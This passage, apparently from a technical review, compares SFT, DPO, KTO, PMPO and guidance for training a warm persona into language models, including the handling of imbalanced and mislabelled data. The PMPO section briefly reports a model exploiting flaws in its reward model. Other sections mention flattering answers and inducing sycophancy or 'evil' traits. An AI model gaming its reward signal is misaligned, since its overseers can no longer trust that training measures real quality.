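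This seems to conflict with *Story Imprinting*, where third-person stories had a strong influence. But the characters in those stories spoke and acted, and the models were trained on little else, while the third-person reflections were short comments scattered through a vast amount of other text. The tests also differed, since following a constitution is harder than mentioning bees. Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs show that third-person text can work in pretraining too. A description of a warm assistant therefore doesn't have to be in the first person, but a brief comment probably should be.

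Reflections on both harmful and harmless documents also worked better than reflections on either kind alone. The persona shows the intended values in all of these reflections and only the context changes, so none of them are negative examples. Minder and colleagues included harmless documents so that the persona would not appear only after harmful text.

Minder and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model. They conclude that post-training determines which persona the assistant becomes, but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models of at most 3 billion parameters and one kind of post-training. Even if it is right, warmth is an easier case than a new constitution, because ordinary pretraining text already describes many warm people. Labelled answers would then only need to select a persona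 the model has learned.

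## Training with and without negative examples

A developer can train a trait into a model without negative examples. Ibrahim and colleagues made five models warmer using SFT on warm rewrites alone. Negative examples can still narrow down which features of the positive examples a model learns, and a few experiments suggest that they also make the trait stronger. How much they help depends heavily on which negatives the developer chooses.

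### The loss on positive examples alone

In SFT on a set of warm answers, the loss is:

L = −Σ log P(answer | message)

Each update makes the tokens of the warm answer more likely and all other tokens less likely, with the largest reductions for those that were most likely before the update. If the model would normally open with "Here are some tips", training on "That sounds stressful" makes its usual opening less likely, even though no example labels that opening as bad.

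SFT therefore includes some contrast with the model's existing habits, but the developer cannot aim it at a particular fault. The update also changes parameters that many answers share, so an answer that resembles the warm one, such as a flattering answer, can become more likely too.

### The loss on pairs

Besides the chosen and rejected answers, DPO needs a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model. For an answer y to a message x, Δ(y) is the amount by which DPO has raised the answer's log probability:

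Δ(y) = log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x)

The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the gradient of this loss into two parts. One raises the probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Both have the same weight, which shrinks as the gap between the answers grows:

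weight = β · σ(−β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

Before training, both values of Δ are zero, so the loss is 0.69 and σ in the weight is 0.5. Suppose both answers have 50 tokens and β is 0.1. If each chosen token becomes about 22% more likely and each rejected token about 18% less likely, the gap between the two values of Δ is 20. The loss is then 0.13 and σ in the weight is 0.12, so the pair has much less influence on further training.

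With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference model to reduce the loss by the same amount. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) sets β to 0.1 for pairs that have nearly the same meaning and differ mainly in a character's style. The stated reason is that a larger value would restrict the style too much, and a smaller one could move the model too far from the reference model.

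The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops more in probability. Developers can add a little ordinary SFT to guard against such problems. Maiya and colleagues added the SFT loss on the chosen answers with a weight of 0.1, along with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

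### When all the warm answers are long

Suppose that the 950 warm answers are all long. A very simple model shows how each loss would affect training on them. It initially gives warm long, warm short, blunt long and blunt short answers with a probability of 25% each. It has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first makes warm answers more likely, and raising the second makes long answers more likely.

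For SFT, the first update to each number is the feature's value in the training answer (1 if present, 0 if absent) minus 0.5, its average in the model's current answers. For DPO, the first update is the feature's value in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected one, multiplied by the weight above. The table leaves out that weight, so update sizes can be compared only within each method.

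| Training data | Push towards warmth | Push towards length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on warm answers, all long | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SFT on warm answers, half long and half short | 0.5 | 0 |
| DPO with a long warm answer chosen over a short blunt one | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with a long warm answer chosen over a long blunt one | 1 | 0 |

If SFT on the long warm answers continues until the model is warm 90% of the time, its answers will also be long 90% of the time. Training on pairs matched for length can make the model warm 90% of the time while leaving half of its answers short.

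But a rejected answer isolates warmth only if it matches the chosen one in other respects. If the rejected answers are all shorter than the chosen ones, DPO trains for length just as SFT does. A developer can also avoid this without negatives, by collecting warm answers of varied length. Matched pairs are most useful for features that are hard to vary or that nobody has thought of, because anything the two answers share largely cancels out.

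Real models have far more than two features, and the features interact. In Google DeepMind's chats, too many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Matched pairs would have helped only if the rejected answers opened the same way.

### Four kinds of negative example

Each negative example in the table could be paired with the same warm answer to the user panicking about a presentation: "That sounds stressful. Do one practice run tonight, then rest."

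| Kind of negative | Rejected answer | Main difference from the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite trait | "Stop being so dramatic. Do one practice run tonight, then rest." | Hostility instead of sympathy |
| The model's ordinary answer | "Here are some tips: rehearse once, prepare notes and sleep well." | No sympathy, and a different format |
| Off-topic answer | "The Danube flows through ten countries." | The subject |
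| Near miss | "That sounds stressful. But everyone will love whatever you say!" | Flattery instead of useful advice |

A negative example with the opposite trait, such as an insulting answer when training for warmth, gives a clear contrast, but chat models rarely insult people who ask for help. DPO could reduce the loss by making insults even rarer, with little change to the answers that users normally get. The model's ordinary answer is a better negative example for changing its default manner. An off-topic answer is easy to produce, but the model could learn to prefer the warm answer just by staying on topic, without becoming warmer.

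Negative examples that nearly match the target can teach a model to tell warmth from traits that resemble it. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) gives this reason for not using exact opposites. Its training data were essays by people labelled high or low on each of the Big Five traits. For each essay, the researchers randomly picked three rejected essays from those whose labels differed in at least one trait. If every rejected essay had differed in all five, the model could not have learned what distinguishes two people who differ in only one.

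The lower-ranked answers in Anthropic's 2024 method also came close to what was wanted, because Claude wrote all of its answers to fit the same traits. They differed from the higher-ranked answers much less than an insult differs from a warm answer.

### SFT and DPO with the opposite trait

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two losses on personality traits, using opposite traits as negatives. They took 10,000 everyday social situations and generated ten replies to each, one for the high and one for the low level of every Big Five trait. To make the replies resemble how people write, they used models trained on 846,304 Facebook posts by people with personality scores. When the target was high openness, for example, DPO trained the model to prefer the high-openness reply to the low-openness one, and the reverse when the target was low openness.

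The trained models answered two standard questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO, both scored from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score across the five traits for high and low target levels.

| Questionnaire and model | Instruction only, high / low | SFT, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, Llama 3 8B | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| BFI, Llama 3 70B | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
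| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 8B | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 70B | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues found no substantial difference in trait scores between SFT and DPO. However, there was little room for a difference, because an instruction alone already moved the larger model's scores nearly to both ends of the scale. The prompts for the trained models also named the trait and its level, so the scores do not show which method would better change a model's default personality. In another test, on new social situations, DPO better reproduced the vocabulary typical of each trait.

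The larger model averaged 54.5% on reasoning tests in five areas before trait training. SFT raised the average to 60.1% for high trait levels and 59.1% for low ones, while DPO lowered it to 48.3% and 53.4%. The worst case was mathematics with high neuroticism, where the DPO version scored 22.1% and the SFT version 59.4%. For a developer who wants a trait without side effects, these results favour training on positive examples alone, at least over DPO with opposite traits as negative examples.

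### SFT and DPO with near misses

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) is the closest like-for-like test, though it is small. Cho and colleagues first trained a network to condition the model on five personality scores, much as Milano and Marocco did. This made the traits stronger but the dialogue less natural, so they added a DPO stage. For each of 200 random personality profiles, the model wrote five candidate replies. Another model scored each reply for naturalness and subtracted points when the reply's personality seemed to differ from the profile. The highest-scoring reply became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

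In the test, two copies of the model with different profiles talked to each other, and judge models picked the one that showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Training after the personality network | Judges picked the right speaker | Naturalness, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| SFT on the best replies | 69.7% | 41.3 |
| DPO on the best and worst replies | 75.3% | 43.0 |

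Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best replies made the dialogue more natural but did not strengthen the traits, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains on rejected replies, improved both. The experiment used one model and one random seed, with 100 dialogues per version, so the 5.6-point gap between SFT and DPO amounts to about six dialogues. This is weak evidence that negative examples help, though the experiment concerns personality directly and both methods used the same chosen replies.

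The replies in each pair also need to differ clearly enough. When Cho and colleagues scored replies for naturalness alone, most sets of five ended in a tie, leaving only 37 usable pairs, down from 198. Judges then picked the right speaker only 62.7% of the time, and naturalness fell to 19.4, even though it was the only quality the replies had been scored on.

### SFT and DPO with the model's ordinary answer

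In *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*, Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025) made negative examples by removing the character description from the prompt. A model answered once with the description and once without it, and DPO favoured the answer written with it. Because the same model wrote both answers, the description accounted for most of the difference between them.

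In one 7-billion-parameter model, the average score for staying in character was 2.540 with a prompt alone, 2.551 after SFT and 2.616 with the full method. The full method added a DPO stage and had the model ask itself five questions about the character before each reply. With the questions but without DPO, the score was 2.556, so DPO seems to have produced most of the small gain. Scores across all the models tested ranged from about 1.8 to 2.8. The character description was still in the prompt at test time, so these scores measure role-play rather than a default persona.

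### What each stage of open character training adds

Maiya and colleagues also used the ordinary answers of the model being trained (the student) as the rejected answers, but a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers in character. The messages came from a general dataset and a new set written to bring out the trait described in each statement, such as situations that invite humour. The new messages greatly reduced the amount of training needed.

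These pairs differ in persona and in any other habits that distinguish the two models' writing. If the teacher wrote longer answers or used more lists, the student could learn those habits along with the trait. Having the student write both answers, as Ji and colleagues did, would remove much of these other differences, although a small model may be less able to act out the character.

The next stage used only positive examples. The model trained with DPO wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself. It also held 2,000 conversations with itself, in which both speakers had the persona. The researchers then ran SFT on all 12,000 texts. They call this stage introspection and hoped it would add character details missing from the original list.

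In a test of how firmly the persona held, the original model answered a message in its usual manner, and the trained model was then asked to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the persona from the trained model's answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, averaged over the eleven personas.

| Model | F1 after DPO only | F1 after DPO and introspection | How often a judge found the version with introspection more coherent |
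|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

After DPO alone, the models more often returned to the style of the earlier answer. Introspection training used no rejected answers and made the persona much more stable. But it also added 12,000 training texts, and the researchers did not compare it with training on the same amount of other in-character text, so the benefit may come partly from the extra training.

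Another result suggests that a developer may not need examples of the opposite trait. Maiya and colleagues asked models to adopt one of two traits and had a judge identify which they had chosen. Training for a loving persona made the models choose traits such as arrogance less often, even though the list of traits used in training described only wanted ones and the rejected answers were ordinary. The models apparently used what they already knew about loving characters to infer which traits the persona excludes.

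The experiment did not include a model trained by SFT on the teacher's answers alone, so we can't tell how much the rejected answers contributed.

### Large effects of negatives on factual questions

The most striking results for negatives come from tests of answer accuracy, so they apply to personas only by analogy. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They scored each option in a multiple-choice test by subtracting its log probability in the second copy from its log probability in the first:

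score = log P(answer | copy trained on correct answers) − log P(answer | copy trained on wrong answers)

This combination is called Likra, short for likelihood ratio. The original model, Mistral 7B, got 60% of the questions right. SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and Likra reached 81%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct ones typically added less than one.

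Likra did almost as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. That version was trained only on wrong answers, yet it clearly beat SFT that used the same number of correct answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much new science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, and that the negative examples helped it separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

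The negative examples included several kinds of wrong answer. One near miss was "salt water", an original option for the question of which substance is a compound. Other negatives were answers to different science questions or text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%.

SFT on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. If personality training works similarly, flattering answers would stay about as likely as before, because they closely resemble warm ones. The comparison is imperfect because many answers can be warm, while a science question has only one correct option. Likra also can't easily generate text, so the researchers did not test whether subtraction improves free conversation.

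### When the rejected answers matter during training

Wang and colleagues studied the two halves of the DPO gradient, one from the chosen answers and one from the rejected answers, in models trained for general helpfulness. At several points in training, they measured whether each half was moving the model towards the answers it would give at the end. On messages like those in training, the chosen answers accounted for most of this movement. On messages from a different dataset, the chosen answers accounted for most of it early in training, and the rejected answers did later.

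This suggests that negative examples could matter most for messages unlike the training examples, where a developer most wants a trait to appear. But training needed both the chosen and the rejected answers. Removing the rejected answers early in training made the final model worse, as did removing the chosen answers late, even though each was pushing the model away from the final answers at that stage. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from chosen to rejected answers outperformed standard DPO in three models. The researchers did not measure personality, so a developer training for warmth would have to test this schedule separately.

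### How positive examples can supply their own contrast

*Persona Dosing* describes a training method that uses no negative examples. The researchers kept the language model frozen and trained a controller, a small network that changes the model's internal activity to fit a written description of a trait. The controller learned from high-scoring answers for seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, and from 200 generic examples.

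Training still provided several kinds of contrast. The descriptions used meaningful words, such as "excessive flattery, insincere praise", which the model already understood from pretraining. One controller had to produce all seven traits, and the loss included a small penalty when different descriptions led to similar changes. A humorous answer could therefore help define sycophancy without being labelled "not sycophantic".

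*Persona Dosing* compares the controller with a method that does use negative examples. That method subtracts the model's average activity when told to avoid a trait from its activity when told to show it. With answers kept reasonably coherent, the controller's average score over three traits was 75.1 out of 100 in Llama, compared with 41.9 for subtraction. The scores were 82.3 and 64.0 in Qwen, and 86.0 and 68.2 in Gemma.

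Much of the controller's lead over subtraction in Qwen and Gemma came from the trait "evil". In Qwen, the controller scored 71.5 on that trait and subtraction scored 3.3, but subtraction did slightly better on sycophancy and clearly better on hallucination. The two methods differ in far more than their use of negative examples, so the result shows only that positive examples were enough to produce strong traits on request. Adding negative examples to the controller's training might still have helped.

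Other recent projects also use positives in their SFT stage:

- Minder and colleagues used no system prompt in post-training, so the model learned the persona entirely from the assistant's answers, most of which came from general instruction data.
- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes generating answers under a constitution, keeping those whose text and reasoning agreed with it, and mixing them with maths and coding problems. The later reinforcement learning stage scored new answers against the constitution, so the full method did include a signal against bad ones.

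Generic examples can help preserve a model's other abilities, but they do not show it what to avoid, as rejected answers do. A plain answer to a maths question shows the model how to answer that kind of question, but not how to reply to a panicking user. Because a model can learn to show a trait only on certain topics, a developer who wants warmth everywhere should make some of the generic answers warm too.

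A developer can also use the model's own ordinary wording as the negative example, without labelling any answers. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be cautious with money and other resources. The model wrote an answer, and a frozen copy with a constitution in its prompt assigned a probability to each token. Training then made tokens more probable if they were more likely under the constitution, and less probable if they were less likely under it.

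They compared this method with SFT on 1,000 worked answers and DPO on 600 pairs, both in the format of the main test. When they changed the format, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the SFT and DPO versions. In the two Gemma models, SFT and DPO did as well or better. When the changed test had no fixed options, the SFT and DPO models often still answered in their training format and staked everything on a gamble. The rejected answers in DPO had not prevented the model from learning an irrelevant pattern.

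### How equal the comparisons are

No comparison of SFT and DPO on personality holds both data and compute equal. DPO processes two answers for every message and needs probabilities from the reference model, so it uses more compute than SFT on the same number of messages.

| Comparison | Data | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Same chosen replies, with rejected ones added for DPO | More computation per example for DPO |
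| Li and colleagues | Same dialogues, with opposite replies added for DPO | More computation per example for DPO |
| Ji and colleagues | Existing dialogues for SFT, the model's own answers for DPO | Self-questioning before replies in the full method |
| Dhoot and colleagues | 1,000 answers, 600 pairs, or 960 messages without answers | Different training procedures, and a choice of the best of 12 constitutions |
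| Hamdan and Yuret, wrong answers alone | Equal numbers of correct or wrong answers | Two models needed at test time |

Only Hamdan and Yuret's comparison roughly matches both the number of examples and the amount of training, and it does not concern personality. A fairer test for warmth would be to train one copy of a model on 950 pairs of warm and rejected answers and another on 1,900 warm answers, with about the same amount of text and computation. If the copy trained on pairs still did better, the rejected answers would probably be the reason.

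The invented file doesn't contain such pairs, because its 950 warm and 50 blunt answers respond to different messages. Some methods, such as KTO, accept separate positive and negative examples. To use DPO, the developer could have the original model answer the 950 messages again and use its ordinary answers as the rejected ones. Reviewers would need to remove pairs in which the ordinary answer was just as warm, and the developer could then keep only the pairs whose two answers are similar in length.

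## Many positive labels and few negative ones

The invented file has 19 warm answers for every blunt one. If the labels are tags in front of the answers, this ratio means that using them improves the model's predictions only slightly. If they are signs outside the text, the blunt answers have little influence unless the developer gives them more weight, which also magnifies the effect of any labelling mistakes.

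### How much a label can tell the model

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at it. If a share s of the labels are positive, the entropy in bits is:

H = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

A file with equal numbers of warm and blunt answers has a label entropy of 1 bit. With 950 warm answers and 50 blunt ones, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, and if every label is "warm" it is zero.

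Reading the label also can't lower the loss on an answer, on average, by more than the label's entropy. The training loss uses natural logarithms, so 0.29 bits is 0.20 in its units, or 0.004 per token for a 50-token answer. If all 1,000 labels are "warm", their entropy is zero, and a model that ignores the label can predict the answers as well as one that reads it. The label can still affect training through what the model has already learned about the word.

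The number of blunt answers matters as well as their share. A file with 95,000 warm and 5,000 blunt answers has the same label entropy as one with 950 warm and 50 blunt answers, but it contains 100 times as many examples of bluntness. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiments, the sharpest gains came between 64 and 256 wrong answers, so 50 would have been slightly too few to reach that range, even with a separate copy of the model trained on them.

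### Amplifying the label with guidance

A developer can try to strengthen a weak label when the model is in use. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a technique for this from image generation. The software runs the model with and without the label and amplifies the difference between the two predictions:

score(x) = log P(x) + g · [log P(x | warm) − log P(x)]

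It then converts the scores into probabilities. Setting g to 0 gives the model's unlabelled behaviour, 1 gives its ordinary behaviour after "warm", and higher values exaggerate the label's effect. When Sanchez and colleagues told the chat model GPT4All to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it wrote a flat summary. With g at 5, it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

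GPT4All already knew what enthusiasm was, so the instruction made a large difference for guidance to amplify. A tag learned from the 950/50 file makes a much smaller one, because unlabelled text from that file is nearly all warm:

P(x) = 0.95 · P(x | warm) + 0.05 · P(x | not warm)

An answer can therefore be at most 1/0.95 times as likely after "warm" as without a label, so the term in square brackets can't exceed log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. With equal numbers of warm and blunt answers, the limit would be 0.69.

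Suppose again that 60% of warm answers and no blunt ones open with a sympathetic phrase. The table shows how often a model that had learned these proportions perfectly would open with such a phrase.

| Guidance strength g | 500 warm and 500 blunt answers | 950 warm and 50 blunt answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 30% | 57% |
| 1 (label, no amplification) | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 71% |

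The limit applies only to increases. Guidance can make openings that occur only in blunt answers far less likely, but these are already rare after "warm".

The calculation also assumes that the model has learned the unlabelled mixture, which requires some training examples without a label. Korbak and colleagues left the label off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved general ability and hardly affected the amount of unwanted text. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes training a robot-control model with the labels "Advantage: positive" and "Advantage: negative", and dropping the label 30% of the time. A later robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), replaced these phrases with special tokens, including a "null" token. If every example in the warmth file has a tag, the model's untagged answers may stay closer to its original manner. Guidance would then have a larger difference to amplify,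 but its effect would be harder to predict.

Another version of guidance compares "warm" with "not warm" instead of with no label. The 19-to-1 ratio doesn't limit how much those two can differ. But the model would learn "not warm" largely from 50 answers, so guidance would also amplify any accidental feature they share, such as their length.

A developer can also make the positive label rarer. *π∗0.6* set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstrations counted as positive in pretraining, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts did in later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where imitating good demonstrations had made the robot reliable but slow, only about 10% counted as positive. By the same calculation, the bracketed term is at most 1.2 when 30% of examples are positive and at most 2.3 when 10% are.

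Strong guidance could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they preferred a stricter threshold and used values of g between 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helped. Increasing guidance gave more reliable gains in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, where Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) trained systems to act from recorded attempts. Sanchez and colleagues found that strong guidance made language models' answers to maths problems worse.

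For the warmth file, this approach would mean scoring the answers and tagging only the warmest 300 or so as "warm". It needs no new data, but the tag would mean "unusually warm", and the model might learn to gush.

### Labelling errors among the blunt answers

Suppose that 950 of the answers really are warm, 50 are blunt, and reviewers mislabel 2% of each kind. They would label 19 warm answers and 49 blunt ones "not warm". Of those 68 answers, 28% would be warm, while only one of the 932 answers labelled "warm" would be blunt.

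| Reviewers' error rate | Answers labelled "not warm" | Share of these that are really warm | The same share in a file with 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68 | 28% | 2% |
| 5% | 95 | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 140 | 68% | 10% |

If the labels are tags in the text, a 2% error rate would teach the model to open with sympathy about 17% of the time after "not warm", when it should never do so. If the labels are instead plus or minus signs outside the text, the same error rate would make training lower the probability of 19 good answers. This has little effect when training raises the probability of 931 others. But if the developer gives the two labels equal total weight, each answer labelled "not warm" counts 13.7 times as much as one labelled "warm". The 19 mistakes then cancel about 28% of the push towards warmth, at least at the start of training.

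Automatic labelling has a related problem. If 95% of answers are warm, a classifier that labels every answer warm is right 95% of the time. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) describes this problem with database records, where one class sometimes made up 5% or less of the training examples. Language models usually reached very high accuracy but were poor at ranking examples of one class above those of the other. A developer should therefore check how many of the known blunt answers a classifier finds, and how many of its "not warm" labels are correct.

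The easiest correction is to review the 68 negatives again. If the second review has the same error rate as the first and its mistakes are independent, keeping only the answers labelled "not warm" both times would leave about 48 blunt answers and, on average, fewer than one warm one. Reviewers would probably mislabel borderline answers both times, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

### Learning from unpaired answers with KTO

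Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only one answer per message and a label marking it as good or bad, so unlike DPO it can use the file as it is. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO uses the same quantity as DPO, Δ(y), which is how much training has raised the log probability of answer y. It compares this with a reference point, z₀, which estimates how far the model has moved overall. The losses for one answer are:

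good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(Δ(y) − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − Δ(y)))]

Here λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers, and σ and β have the same roles as in DPO. To estimate z₀, the software pairs each message in a batch with the answer to a different message, averages Δ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the model makes all sorts of answers more likely regardless of the message, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

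The update from each answer is proportional to σ(β(Δ(y) − z₀)) · [1 − σ(β(Δ(y) − z₀))], which is largest when Δ(y) equals z₀ and shrinks as they move apart. With β at 0.1, it falls to 42% of its maximum when they differ by 20, and to 7% when they differ by 40. This offers some protection against labelling errors. Once the model has become much warmer, a warm answer labelled "not warm" has a Δ(y) far above z₀, so it contributes little to the KTO update. The protection is weak early in training, and a correctly labelled answer that is hard to learn can also contribute little for the same reason.

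*KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, recommends choosing the weights so that the total for good answers is 1 to 1.5 times the total for bad ones:

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad answers. For the 950/50 file with λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 12.7 and 19. With the default of 1 for both, the ratio would be 19, far outside the range. The paper allows more weight on bad answers when avoiding them matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

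In the main test of unequal classes, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama 7B. That left one good answer for every ten bad ones, and they set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. GPT-4, as judge, still picked this model's answers at least as often as those of a model trained with DPO on the full data. The warmth file has the opposite imbalance. However, when the researchers varied the weights on three combined datasets, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best whichever class was smaller. On a fourth dataset, UltraFeedback, equal totals worked best.

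The weights KTO gives to good and bad answers can make a substantial difference. With equal weights and equal numbers of good and bad answers from UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% on school maths problems. Doubling the weight on good answers (λ_D) reduced the score to 43.0%, and halving that weight reduced the score to 47.0%.

KTO still worked with only one answer per message. In a test with Mistral 7B, GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, even though KTO used 72% less data. The margin of error was large enough that the two methods may be equally good. With no bad answers at all, KTO did about as well as SFT, averaging 29.6 or 31.1 over six benchmarks, depending on β, compared with 29.7 for SFT. If every label in the warmth file is "warm", a developer therefore has little reason to use KTO.

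*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as well suited to limited or imbalanced feedback and applies it to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) compares DPO, KTO and a third method on classifying texts about mental health. It tests rebalancing the classes in a separate experiment because such methods can be very sensitive to the mix of classes.

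The best balance may also depend on the task. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gave the best validation results when good answers had half the weight of bad ones. The ratio of the weights mattered, but doubling both changed little. These weights apply to individual answers, so they aren't directly comparable with KTO's totals. None of these studies involved training a personality trait, so a developer should probably treat KTO's range as a starting point for warmth.

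### Learning from good or bad answers alone

A method from Google DeepMind allows a developer to use only one kind of feedback. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, call it PMPO. Training maximises:

α · (mean log P over good answers) − (1 − α) · (mean log P over bad answers) − β · KL(P_ref, P)

Training uses only good answers when α is 1, only bad answers when α is 0, and both when α is in between. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the reference model.

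Because the formula averages the two groups separately, their sizes cancel out. If the developer takes the averages over the whole file and sets α to 0.5, each blunt answer counts 19 times as much as each warm one. Setting λ_U = 19 in KTO makes the same correction and magnifies labelling errors in the same way.

Training on bad answers requires the KL term because a log probability has no lower limit. Without that term, the model can keep improving its score by making a blunt answer less likely, even when the probability shifts to nonsense instead of warm answers. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the term by asking what the reference model would look like with its bad answers removed. Its other answers should keep the same relative probabilities, and the KL term preserves them.

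In the derivation, the KL term should be stronger when bad answers are rarer. When training uses only bad answers, the term's weight, β, is one divided by their share of the reference model's answers. That gives 2 when half of the answers are bad, which is the value Abdolmaleki and colleagues used. For the 950/50 file it gives 20, assuming that the original model wrote the answers. Even if training then worked perfectly, it could only remove the 5% of answers that are blunt, without making the others any warmer.

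Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B with 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad. Training worked with either group alone but was faster with both. The model trained on both also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest, after which its answers did worse in separate comparisons judged by GPT-4.

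Negative feedback had a much larger effect in a robot experiment on stacking blocks. Imitating all the recorded attempts earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the good ones earned 27. Imitating all of them while penalising bad actions earned 77, and also giving good actions extra weight earned 93. But many of the recordings were bad, and the researchers deliberately built the dataset so that negative feedback would help. A file in which 95% of the examples are warm has far less bad behaviour to correct. The language experiment used equal numbers of good and bad answers, so neither test shows how well PMPO works with 19 positive examples for every negative one.

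### Reweighting, repeating, generating or dropping

The table compares the main remedies for the 950/50 file.

| Remedy | Total weight, warm : blunt | Different blunt answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss on blunt answers by 19 | 950 : 950 | 50 | Magnifies labelling errors |
| Include each blunt answer 19 times | 950 : 950 | 50 | The same, and the model may memorise them |
| Generate 900 more blunt answers | 950 : 950 | 950 | The model may learn the generator's habits |
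| Drop the labels and the blunt answers | 950 : 0 | 0 | No examples of what to avoid |

*Beyond Answering* (2026) describes reweighting at almost the same ratio. The researchers trained a video assistant to decide at each step whether to speak, and more than 94% of the decisions were to stay silent. They averaged the loss separately for "silent" and "respond" and gave both averages the same weight. They also used focal weighting, which multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct decision and γ sets the strength. This reduces the influence of easy examples. Mislabelled answers are often hard examples, so focal weighting could increase the effect of labelling errors. KTO, in contrast, reduces the influence of very hard examples.

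Repeating the blunt answers has the same average effect as reweighting but spreads it more evenly across batches. With reweighting, about one in five random batches of 32 answers would contain no blunt answer, while the others would have a few with very large weights. *DeepPrune* (2025) reports a milder form of repetition for data split 80 to 20, doubling the smaller class and adding focal weighting. That leaves a ratio of two to one, and a developer with few negatives may prefer such a partial correction to 19 copies of each.

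The inoculation and story experiments provide the closest evidence from personality traits. In the inoculation experiments, repeating the clean examples helped more if their prompts also varied. In the story experiments, 100 stories out of 6,000 taught a conditional trait without any reweighting. Neither these experiments nor the tests of KTO and PMPO used positive and negative trait labels at 19 to 1, so the weights suggested for the warmth file are still an extrapolation.

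Generating new blunt answers adds variety to the training data, unlike duplicating existing ones. The developer could ask a model for a competent but blunt answer to each of the 950 messages that already have a warm one, which would also produce pairs for DPO. As with other pairs, the same model should ideally write both answers. Blunt answers that narrowly miss being warm would probably be more useful for training than insulting ones.

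With tags, balancing the data by any of these methods can also make the model blunter when the prompt has no tag. If the developer leaves some examples untagged and balances those too, half of the untagged answers the model learns from are blunt. In the earlier example, sympathetic openings without a tag would fall from 57% to 30%. That is acceptable if the software will always add "warm" to the prompt, but harmful if the model should be warm by default. The developer can avoid this by balancing only the tagged examples and leaving only warm answers untagged. KTO and PMPO don't have this problem because they make blunt answers less likely instead of teaching the model to write them.

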